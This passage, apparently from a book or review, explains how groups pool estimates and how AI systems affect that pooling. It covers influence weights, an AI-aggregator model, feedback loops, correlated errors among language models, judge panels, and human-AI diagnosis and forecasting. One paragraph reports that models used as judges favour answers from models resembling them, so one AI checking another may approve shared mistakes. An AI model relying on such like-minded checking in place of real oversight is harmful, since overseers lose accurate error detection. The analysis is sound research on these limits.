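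As Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain, this final number is a weighted average of the starting estimates. A member's *influence weight* is the share of the group's final judgment that traces back to that member's initial opinion. To find these weights, suppose we ignore the first round and treat the estimates after it as the starting ones. The group must still reach the same final number. This holds for all possible estimates only if

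*s* = *sT*,

where *s* lists the influence weights and each row of *T* lists how one member divides their attention. In words, your influence is the sum of your listeners' influence, with each listener counted in proportion to the attention they pay you.

In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, with names added here, Ann divides her attention equally between Ben and Cai, Ben listens only to Ann, and Cai listens only to Ben. Ann and Ben each end up with 40% of the influence and Cai with 20%. If they start with guesses of 100, 200 and 300, they settle on 180 rather than the plain average of 200.

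Golub and Jackson then ask when a very large group will reach the truth, assuming that the starting estimates are independent and correct on average. They show that the group's final estimate approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks towards zero. This condition fails if everyone keeps giving some minimum share of attention, directly or indirectly, to the same few people. How quickly the members agree does not affect whether they are right.

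### How many judgments a group is worth

Unequal influence also makes estimates worse in small groups. If members' errors are independent and have the same variance, the variance of the final estimate is that variance multiplied by the sum of the squared influence weights. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the effective number of judgments, which is the number of independent judgments that would be as informative as the group's actual ones.

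If five members each have a weight of 0.2, their squared weights sum to 5 × 0.04 = 0.20, so the group is worth five judgments. If one member, the leader, has a weight of 0.6 and the others have 0.1 each, the sum is 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40, and the group is worth only 2.5. These unequal weights arise, for example, if in every round all five members, including the leader, give the leader's latest estimate a weight of 60%, the leader gives the other four 10% each, and those four keep 40% for their own estimates.

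The same calculation works for the three ways of connecting ten members described at the start, if members give their own estimate and each contact's estimate equal weight.

| Arrangement | Largest influence weight | Effective number of judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 10% | 10 |
| Fully connected | 10% | 10 |
| One hub linked to the other nine | 36% | 5.8 |

In this model, adding links to the ring speeds up agreement but doesn't change the final estimate. Adding a hub does change it. The hub's influence falls only to one third as its group grows, so recruiting more people barely helps, and even a group of thousands is worth fewer than nine judgments.

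Giving one person extra influence can still improve the group's estimate if that person knows more. In the group of five, giving the leader a weight of 0.6 is more accurate than equal weights if the variance of the leader's error is less than 37.5% of each other member's. A weight of 0.6 is ideal if the leader's variance is one sixth of each other member's.

### When seeing other people's estimates helps

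People may not follow DeGroot's rule, so the effect of seeing others' estimates needs testing. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. Each student sat alone and gave five estimates for each of six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. Students earned money for each estimate within 40% of the truth. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everybody's individual estimates, or nothing.

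Seeing either kind of information sharply reduced the spread of the estimates without significantly reducing the group's error. The correct answer also tended to lie nearer the edge of the range. An observer had to include, on average, about one more estimate on each side of the middle to enclose it than in groups that saw nothing. The students nevertheless became more confident in their estimates.

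This doesn't mean that the individual students got worse. The squared error of a group's average equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. Suppose two people guess 80 and 140 when the truth is 100. Their average, 110, has a squared error of 100. Their individual squared errors average 1,000, and the variance is 900. If both move to 110, the group's squared error is still 100, but the average individual squared error has fallen to 100. Each person has gained from the other's guess, but anyone who asks both now gets the same wrong answer twice.

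Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, compared people's estimates before and after they saw one another's answers. They randomly assigned participants to a decentralised network, where everyone had the same number of contacts, a centralised network, where one person had far more than the others, or a control group without contact. The average estimate became more accurate in the decentralised networks. In the centralised networks, the average moved towards the central person's estimate and was as likely to get worse as to improve.

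The estimates improved because people whose first estimates were more accurate changed them less, which gave them more influence than they would have in a simple average. Suppose the truth is 100, two members of a group guess 110 and three guess 150. Their average is 134. All five see one another's estimates, and in each round the accurate two each move 20% of the way towards the average of the other four, while the other three each move 40%. Each accurate member then has twice as much influence as each inaccurate one, and the group settles on about 127. If the two rates are swapped, it settles on 140.

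Chance may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Lorenz and colleagues had only 24 combinations of group and question in each condition, and the group's error did fall slightly, mainly when students saw the average. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) also questions their result, citing earlier work in which people became more accurate after receiving statistics or arguments from others. But the gain that Becker and colleagues found is not guaranteed either, since groups in Becker's later experiment on financial forecasts settled near the average of their independent estimates.

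The effect of influence also depends on how the starting estimates are distributed. On the murder question, the true figure was 198 and the students' median guess was 170, but a few enormous guesses pulled the average up to 838. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) argue in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* that unequal influence can help in such cases, because a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to be one of the people with an enormous guess. In their reanalysis of four experiments, with 2,885 participants and 54 tasks, groups were more likely to improve after interacting when the starting estimates had a long upper tail. When the estimates were more evenly spread, equal influence worked better.

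Their measure counts how often a group gets closer to the truth, which can hide large increases in error. Suppose five people guess 60, 80, 100, 130 and 1,000, and the truth is 100. The average is 274. If one person leads with a third of the influence and all five share the rest equally, the result is closer to the truth for four of the five possible leaders, at between 203 and 226. If the leader is the person who guessed 1,000, the result is 516. Averaged over the five possible leaders, the error is the same as with equal influence. Taking the median avoids this risk if the group collects the estimates before anyone sees the others'.

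### An AI that learns from everyone and advises everyone

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI to DeGroot's model. It has no information of its own. It learns from people's opinions and sends back a single answer, which people average into their next opinions. Four quantities describe the process:

- **Training weights** are the shares of the AI's training data that come from different people or groups. They add up to 1.
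- **Reliance** (β) is the weight a person gives to the AI's answer. The remaining weight, 1 − β, goes to the people they listen to.
- **Updating speed** depends on ρ, a number between 0 and 1. The AI's new answer is ρ times its previous answer plus 1 − ρ times the weighted average of people's current opinions. A low ρ therefore means fast updating.
- The **learning gap** is the distance between the opinion everyone finally shares and the plain average of their starting opinions, which is the best estimate if all of them are equally well informed.

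Acemoglu and colleagues apply this to a majority and a minority whose members mostly talk to their own group. Suppose the majority has 20 members, the minority has ten, and two people are four times as likely to be linked if they belong to the same group. Majority members then give one ninth of their attention to the minority. Minority members give one third of theirs to the majority, because their own group is smaller. Without AI, the majority has 75% of the influence but only 67% of the people.

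The next example adds an AI that gives the majority a training weight of exactly two thirds. The table shows the majority's final share of influence for two patterns of reliance. The ideal share is 66.7%.

| | Minority relies heavily (0.9), majority lightly (0.1) | Majority relies heavily (0.9), minority lightly (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Fast AI (ρ = 0.05) | 76.7% | 64.6% |
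| Slow AI (ρ = 0.95) | 68.8% | 66.4% |

The fast AI increases the majority's excess influence when the minority relies on it, even though its training data represent both groups in proportion to their size. Minority members mostly stop listening to one another, so their starting opinions fade from the conversation. The fast AI soon replaces its early record of those opinions with current opinions, which already give the majority too much weight. The slow AI keeps more of the early record and continues to feed it back.

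### Why no training weight suits every group

A developer who knew how much each group relied on the AI could often correct for this. In the example, lowering the majority's training weight to 60% would make even the fast AI better than no AI for both patterns in the table. But patterns of use vary and change, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for *robust improvement*, meaning training weights that reduce the learning gap for every pattern of reliance and across a range of segregation levels.

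The difficulty is clearest if the AI updates almost instantly and one group relies on it almost completely while the other nearly ignores it. In the example, no single training weight then reduces the learning gap both when the minority relies on the AI and when the majority does. The majority's training weight must be between 22% and 52% in the first case and between 59% and 83% in the second.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that some range of training weights achieves robust improvement if the AI updates more slowly than a threshold speed, and that no range does if it updates faster. Their proof covers ranges of segregation that extend to very high levels. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, links within groups would have to be more than 40 times as likely as links between groups at the top of the range. They note that these conditions are sufficient for the proof but not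 necessary. The conflict in the example already appears when links within groups are only four times as likely.

A very slow AI is easier to get right because the final opinion approaches the average of the starting opinions, weighted by the training weights. With such an AI, any majority weight between about 58% and 75% beats having no AI for a given pattern of reliance in the example.

Segregation alone can raise the majority's influence from 67%, when everyone mixes freely, to at most 80%. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if the majority's training weight exceeds 80%, the AI always widens the learning gap, and more segregation widens it further. Favouring the minority doesn't reliably solve the problem. When reliance on the AI is low and the minority receives more than half of the training weight, the AI helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. It overcorrects when the population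 is well mixed, and when segregation is high, the groups exchange too little information to offset the AI's bias toward the minority.

### One AI or several

A university might have one AI for everybody or separate ones for its medical and engineering schools. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that each group has first-hand knowledge of a different topic. A local AI learns about a topic only from the group that knows it, and that group relies on the AI more than the other group does. They prove that such local AIs reduce the learning gap on both topics compared with having no AI. Replacing them with one global AI makes the gap larger on at least one topic, because the global AI uses the same training weights for both. Giving more weight to the medical school improves the global AI's answers about medicine but worsens its answers about engineering.

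The benefit can be large. Suppose the true value on the minority's topic is 1, the minority knows this, and the majority starts at 0. With the links in the earlier example and no AI, the group settles on 0.25. With a local AI that updates at medium speed (ρ = 0.5), it settles on 0.70 if reliance on the AI is 0.5 in the minority and 0.2 in the majority. With a global AI, the same speed and reliance, and training weights proportional to group size, it settles on only 0.27.

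But much of this advantage comes from the model's assumptions. People who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero and average it with the experts' estimates, whereas real people might say that they don't know. The designer of the local AIs also knows in advance who is well informed. The theorem requires a global AI to use the same weights for both topics, so it wouldn't apply to one that gave doctors more weight on medicine and engineers more weight on engineering. The case for local AIs is strongest when their designer can easily identify the experts but a global AI can't.

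### What an AI with its own knowledge would change

The model's most restrictive assumption is that the AI's only information is what the population believes. Real AI systems also draw on documents and data that the people consulting them have never seen, and they can do calculations. These abilities give the group new information, but the AI also introduces its own errors, which adding more people doesn't average out.

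Suppose an AI's own estimate has half of the final influence and a group of people shares the other half equally. The AI's typical error is one tenth of a person's, and all errors are independent. In a group of 30 people, the AI cuts the typical error of the final estimate from about 18% of one person's error to about 10%. A group of more than 300 people would do better without the AI. People's errors tend to be correlated, which makes large groups less accurate than this calculation assumes, so the AI can help larger groups than the example suggests. The example still fits Golub and Jackson's condition, since a source that keeps a fixed share of everyone's attention eventually limits what a growing group can learn.

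New evidence also complicates the case for slow updating. In the model, people receive all their information at the start, before they influence one another, so an old record of their opinions is valuable. But if a candidate wins a major grant halfway through the committee's discussions, a slow AI will keep repeating forecasts from before the news. An AI that updated quickly on new facts but slowly on people's opinions might avoid both outdated forecasts and the effects of people's influence on one another, though the model doesn't distinguish between facts and opinions.

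The learning gap can also make the harm look larger than it is. In the example with 30 people, the group's estimate is as accurate as an average of 29.1 independent judgments without AI, and 28.7 with the fast AI in the worse of the two patterns. If people's errors are independent and average to zero, the averages of two large groups will both be close to the truth, so it hardly matters which gets more weight. Unequal influence matters much more if the groups have systematically different experiences or biases. But then the plain average of everyone's opinions may not be the right standard, because one group may know more.

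Finally, people in the model never lower their reliance on an AI that keeps misleading them, and they exchange estimates but not reasons. Averaging estimates cannot settle a question whose answer depends on combining facts, as in the connector example. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest letting reliance change in the model and testing their predictions in experiments. A meeting assistant would be convenient to test first, because one that summarises current opinions every few minutes updates quickly even if its underlying model never changes.

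### Experiments on feedback between people and AI

Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested one pass around such a loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

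Acemoglu and colleagues' AI could not have exaggerated the bias in this way, because it only averages. A network trained to predict people's answers can be right more often by exaggerating. If 53% of the answers are "sad" and nothing in the faces helps predict which ones, always answering "sad" is right 53% of the time, while answering "sad" at random 53% of the time is right only about 50%. Glickman and Sharot confirmed that noise in the answers mattered. When they trained the network on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, its bias was also 3 points, but when they added the same bias to random labels, it answered "sad" every time.

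New participants then judged each set, saw another answer and could change their own. Glickman and Sharot varied the source of that answer and what they told participants about it, with 50 people in each condition.

| Source of the other answer | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" in their own first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | Rose from 51% to 61% |
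| AI | Person | 17% | Rose from 51% to 55% |
| People | AI | 32% | Rose from 49% to 55% |
| People | Person | 11% | No significant rise (average 51%) |

The last column counts the answers people gave before they saw the other answer, so it measures what they had learned from earlier rounds. Both the AI's stronger bias and the belief that the answer came from an AI contributed to the effect. When people were told the true source of the other answer, they changed their minds about three times as often after disagreeing with an AI as after disagreeing with a person.

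The same kind of learning can improve judgment. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a set of dots were moving right. Their average error fell from 15.0 percentage points to 13.5 after they worked with an algorithm that was always correct. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about two points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had equal influence by Glickman and Sharot's measures. In a follow-up with 50 people who worked only with the biased algorithm, the bias in participants' estimates grew over time.

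These experiments support the idea that people absorb an AI's errors, but they don't test the claim about updating speed. Glickman and Sharot never retrained the network on the judgments of the people it had influenced, and the participants didn't talk to one another. The face network was also a small, specialised system that learned from noisy answers, so the size of its bias is weak evidence about current language models.

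Asking people to write down their own estimate before they consult an AI keeps its current answer from swaying them, but its earlier answers can still influence them. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first and still drifted towards the AI's bias over repeated rounds. In three experiments with classification tasks, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it. To collect independent estimates, a group may therefore need some members who haven't been using the same AI.

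## Errors that AI systems and their users share

Committee members can share mistakes even if they answer before they talk, just as jurors can when they have all heard the same lying witness. If three people each ask a different AI system how much grant money a candidate will raise, and all three systems overestimate for the same reason, a secret ballot will contain the same mistake three times. Comparing answers from before and after a discussion can reveal errors that spread through talking, but finding errors that were there from the start requires comparing the answers with the truth.

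### What correlated judgments are worth

Suppose *n* people or AI systems estimate the same quantity. Their errors average to zero over many questions and have the same variance, σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is *r*. The variance of the group's average estimate combines *n* individual variances with *n*(*n* − 1) terms for pairs of members:

[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] / *n*² = σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

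The average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judgments:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

Nine judgments with *r* = 0.5 are therefore worth 9/5, or 1.8, independent judgments. As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so the limit for *r* = 0.5 is 2. With *r* = 0.1, nine judgments are worth 5, and the limit is 10.

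Unequal influence reduces the effective number further. If *S* is the sum of the squared influence weights, the group is worth 1/[*r* + (1 − *r*)*S*] judgments. The five-member group whose leader had 60% of the influence was worth 2.5 judgments when errors were independent. With *r* = 0.5, it is worth 1.4. Giving everyone equal influence raises this only to 1.7, because redistributing influence gains little once members share many errors.

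### Measuring agreement apart from accuracy

Two accurate AI models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match 82% of the time. For two models that are right half the time, the expected figure is 50%. A measure called *error consistency* allows for this:

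(observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches).

If the results match on 82% of questions, the accurate pair scores 0 and the less accurate pair scores 0.64.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refine this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability a model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, use a simpler method, counting how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

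Kim and colleagues found that when two AI models both answered a question wrongly, they often chose the same wrong option. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions with four options each, this happened 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models answering another set of questions, most of which had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Some matching above chance is expected, since some wrong options seem plausible to almost everybody. But models also matched more often if they came from the same company, shared a basic design or were similar in size. Even after allowing for these features, more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

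Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. They also had models grade other models' answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen 41%. All nine models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A group that uses one AI to check another may therefore approve the mistakes that both tend to make.

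### Newer models and panels of judges

Developers often use panels of models to grade AI output, and in 2026 researchers began to calculate how many independent judgments such a panel amounts to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better response in each pair from a set called RewardBench.

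| Panel | Study | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small models, each with two prompts | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such questions would have been less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.9.

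Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judgments on such questions, which implies an error correlation between 0.08 and 0.16. He drew the ten answers at random from the 100 recorded for each question, so they don't come from ten people who each answered every question. The comparison also favours people because their majority defines the correct answer.

In Hossain and colleagues' study, models from different companies were about as correlated as models from the same company. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models make similar errors, and extends it to models released in 2026. But part of the pattern could come from mistakes in the tests. Suppose each judge is right 96% of the time, with independent errors, but the answer key is wrong for 4% of the pairs. The judges will then appear to be wrong 7.7% of the time, and their apparent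 errors will have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels barely affected the correlation among the small models. However, those models make so many mistakes that a few wrong labels hardly matter, so this check is less reassuring about the strongest models.

Results from other tests are more mixed. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tests common sense with trick questions. The pairs with the most similar failures were all weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.7's failures were the most unusual. But the comparison doesn't adjust for accuracy, and models that fail often will share more failures by chance. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 15 small models also shared errors when estimating quantities. The correlation between their errors was about 0.65 once extreme questions no longer dominated the calculation,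 and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families.

Choosing models from different families may therefore help less than people expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows why, using the probability that two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts a fraction *p* of false claims, and *r* is the correlation between the two models' acceptance of them, this probability is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 20%, lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the probability from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping *r* at 0.36 but lowering *p* to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. In the paper's tests of 15 models, pairing different families lowered the correlation by about 0.1, but how often both models accepted a false claim fell by only a percentage point with one way of reading the models' judgments and rose slightly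 with another.

### Fifteen models and Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models without internet access. The test included 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

| | Questions right | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average model | 227 | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 257 | 84.3% |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 276 | 90.5% |
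| At least one model right | 300 | 98.4% |

The vote was useful to anyone who didn't know which model to trust, since it was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models. But if the models had made independent errors, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions. Instead, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The weaker models also lowered the vote's accuracy, because each counted as much as Gemini, and the weakest was right only 57.7% of the time. But the weaker models alone can't explain why the vote lost to Gemini, since 15 models with the same accuracies but independent errors would easily have beaten it.

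Manrique and colleagues conclude from the last row that the models' collective knowledge includes the answers but that voting cannot recover them. The 98.4% is weak evidence of such knowledge, however, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would give at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions. When only one model gives the right answer, it may be by luck, and a committee would have no way to recognise that the answer is right.

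Some of the shared errors had identifiable causes. Two of the ten hardest questions asked about a government resolution that the researchers had not included in the prompt, and another depended on a court ruling from after the models' training. A lawyer who had read either document could have supplied information that adding more of these models could not. A fourth question had a defective answer option, "thirty percent (10%)", so the models' failure on it shows little about their knowledge of law.

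Manrique and colleagues also found that the strongest models gave similar answers, whichever company made them. Claude Opus 4.5's answers, for example, were more like Gemini's than like Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But the researchers measured overall agreement, which is bound to be high between two models that are usually right, so this result doesn't establish that these models make the same mistakes.

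### What an average correlation leaves out

The effective number measures how precise an average is, but it doesn't determine how often a majority vote is right. Suppose models A, B and C each miss two of four questions. In both cases below, every pair shares exactly one mistake, so all the correlations are zero.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on question 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| Wrong on question 2 | A | A and C |
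| Wrong on question 3 | B | B and C |
| Wrong on question 4 | C | Nobody |
| Majority right | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| At least one model right | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, argues that people should measure how often all the models fail on the same question. If they all fail on 5% of questions, no vote or other method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 95% of the time. This limit can't be calculated from the correlations between pairs of models. In Chen's test of 67 models, all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

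A high limit helps only if there is a way to tell which model to believe on each question. Chen tried to train software to choose among 15 models. The first version scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for the best single model, and stronger versions did no better. When Chen asked GPT-5-mini to choose, it picked the same model every time.

### When a weaker member helps

A less accurate member can improve a group's estimate by making different mistakes. Suppose an expert forecasts a candidate's grant income, and a colleague's typical error is twice as large. If their errors are independent, giving the colleague 20% of the weight reduces the typical error of the combined forecast by about 11%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 or more, the best weight for the colleague is zero or less. In general, giving the colleague a small weight helps only if the correlation is below the expert's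 typical error divided by the colleague's.

How much weight a group gives each member matters as much as how different the members are. A simple average of the expert's and the independent colleague's estimates would have a typical error about 12% larger than the expert's own. Groups that can't estimate how reliable their members are may therefore lose accuracy by weighting everyone equally.

In a majority vote among three people, the third vote matters only when the other two disagree. If two members are each right 90% of the time, the third is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 91.8% of the time, slightly more often than either strong member. If only one member is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60%, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, because the weaker members can outvote the strong one.

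Hossain and colleagues saw both outcomes when they added five small models to six of the most capable ones. The small models shared few errors with the others, and the effective number on RewardBench doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 90.0% for the six strong models and 93.3% for a panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a second set of pairs, where strong and weak models were much closer in accuracy, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the panel of three scored 68.0%. These differences are only six to ten pairs, so they could be due to chance, but they are consistent with the arithmetic.

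### Whether doctors catch what models miss

People often have experience that AI systems lack, so their errors could differ enough to make a mixed group worthwhile. The largest test, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), used 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform, with 40,762 sets of diagnoses by physicians. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for five diagnoses in order of probability.

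The researchers translated all the answers into standard medical terms and added up points for each diagnosis, with one point for a first choice, half a point for a second choice, a third of a point for a third choice, and so on. They multiplied each model's points by a weight based on its accuracy on a separate set of cases, and gave all physicians the same weight. Suppose two physicians with weight 1 and a model with weight 1.2 each have a different first choice but the same second choice. The second choice scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.6 and wins, ahead of the model's first choice with 1.2. When physicians and models make different mistakes, the points for wrong answers are spread over many diagnoses, while the points for the correct one add up.

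Adding a model to one or more physicians consistently improved their accuracy. Even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped a little. Adding one of the two best models helped more than adding another physician. Physicians also improved the models' results, even though all five models together outperformed 85% of individual physicians.

The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, compared with 51% of all cases. Groups of five physicians listed it in 55% to 65% of the cases a model missed. The physicians' and models' errors therefore overlapped but were far from identical. When both were wrong, two models chose the same first diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did.

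The physicians and models never talked to each other, so this is evidence for pooling separate answers, not for joint discussion. Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in practice because the platform's editors may have left out both very difficult and very ordinary cases. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so physicians have fewer to correct, and we can't infer from these cases how many of the remaining mistakes physicians would catch.

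Doctors could get some of this benefit without assembling a large group. Zöller and colleagues describe a procedure in which a physician and an AI diagnose a case separately, and a second physician joins only if they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours such independent pooling over showing people the AI's advice. But if the first physician and the AI make the same mistake, no second physician checks the case.

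### Pooling human and AI forecasts

Forecasts are a harder test because nobody can look up the answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, which makes their three forecasts equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people's forecasts would be equivalent to 2.1 independent ones.

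This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If two forecasters both put every question near 50%, their errors will be almost perfectly correlated, because each outcome gives them nearly the same error. Some of the 0.77 therefore comes from unpredictable events rather than shared misconceptions. The human figures come from other questions, on which this effect may have been smaller. But all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, and agreement among them would have hidden that bias.

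A less accurate forecaster can still be valuable if its errors differ from the others'. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model in a pool of AI forecasters, but it was the hardest to replace because its errors were the least like those of the other models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports evidence that AI assistance makes people's forecasts more accurate, even when developers have told the assistant to be overconfident.

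But adding people to a good AI forecaster does not always help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which people and 20 models ranked new business ventures before anyone knew how the ventures would do. Combining the best person's ranking with that of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a correlation of 0.67 with the actual results, lower than Gemini's alone. Every larger combination also did worse than Gemini. The study used simple methods to combine rankings, such as adding them up, so better weights might have helped. The organisers also used the results to identify the best model, and a group making a real decision wouldn't have those results yet.

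### How common tools can narrow what people know

A group of people and AI systems benefits from its human members only while they know or notice things the AI systems don't. If the people all use the same few systems for background reading, their knowledge may become more alike before any meeting starts.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how varied that reading is. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, then split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. Their measure is an effective number of claims. If a model makes four claims equally often, it scores 4. If one claim makes up 70% of its output and the other three make up 10% each, it scores about 2.6.

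Every model scored lower on diversity than a baseline of up to 40 pages from a Google search on the topic. The search results averaged 3,110 and the best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, so the search results were at least 18.7% more diverse than any model's output. The University of Copenhagen wrote in its September 2026 announcement that GPT-5's information was at least 18.7% less varied, but GPT-5's average was 15.7% below the search average.

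The study also found that larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more. Newer models were generally more diverse than older ones, except in the Qwen family, and giving models search results increased their diversity substantially. However, *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that leading models often give a few standard answers when many others would be valid.

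Wright and colleagues' measure of variety counts false claims too, so a more varied set of claims is not necessarily better. Their comparison also describes what many people could find together. One person who reads the first search result may learn less than one who asks a chatbot. The loss of variety matters most for a group whose members are supposed to bring different facts. For five of eight countries, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia articles significantly more than articles in the local language. A committee whose members all rely on these models might therefore miss the same local facts, however many models it consulted.

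Using a common AI does not always make people's mistakes more alike. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had AI help during the task scored 25.7 on a measure of common errors, compared with 47.1 for people without it. They were also more accurate individually, and combining their answers in simulated committees improved accuracy more than combining the answers of people without AI help. The AI probably prevented many of the mistakes people share when the same images mislead them. Whether a common tool reduces the diversity of a group's errors therefore depends on which mistakes it removes and which it adds. Separately, later training on people's answers might amplify any bias.

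### Similar wording and similar beliefs

Much of the evidence that AI makes people more alike concerns their writing. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than the others, while GPT-3 had no significant effect. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), later research found that AI-assisted writing converges in style even when people use models from different companies.

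Similar style need not mean similar opinions. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied the effect of language models on 880,000 texts. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), they found that the writing became more uniform while the core content stayed the same. The same review describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which people who received story ideas from a model wrote stories that were individually better but more similar to one another. In that experiment, the model supplied content as well as wording.

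*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) distinguishes similarity in claims, themes and examples from similarity in phrasing. Two members of a hiring committee might have the same assistant polish their reports and still support different candidates for different reasons. The similar wording would not make their combined judgment less useful. Two reports written in very different styles might still repeat the same false claim about a candidate's publications. To find out whether AI use has made a group's errors more correlated, a researcher would have to compare members' private judgments with the truth, preferably after randomly assigning some members to work without AI.

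Spiro looked for such an effect on beliefs by tracking 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those language models later gave, but they also moved towards the truth, which explained most of the shift. The remaining effect of the models was too small to distinguish from zero. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, and it used the first forecasts recorded after the start of February 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for about two months. The study is therefore weak evidence about people who have since consulted AI systems every day for years.

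## When dissent is withheld or outvoted

Suppose two members of the hiring committee favour candidate B, and the third has read something that makes A the better choice. The third member may vote for B in public while still privately preferring A, which is called withheld dissent. They may instead argue for A and lose the vote, or come to prefer B as well.

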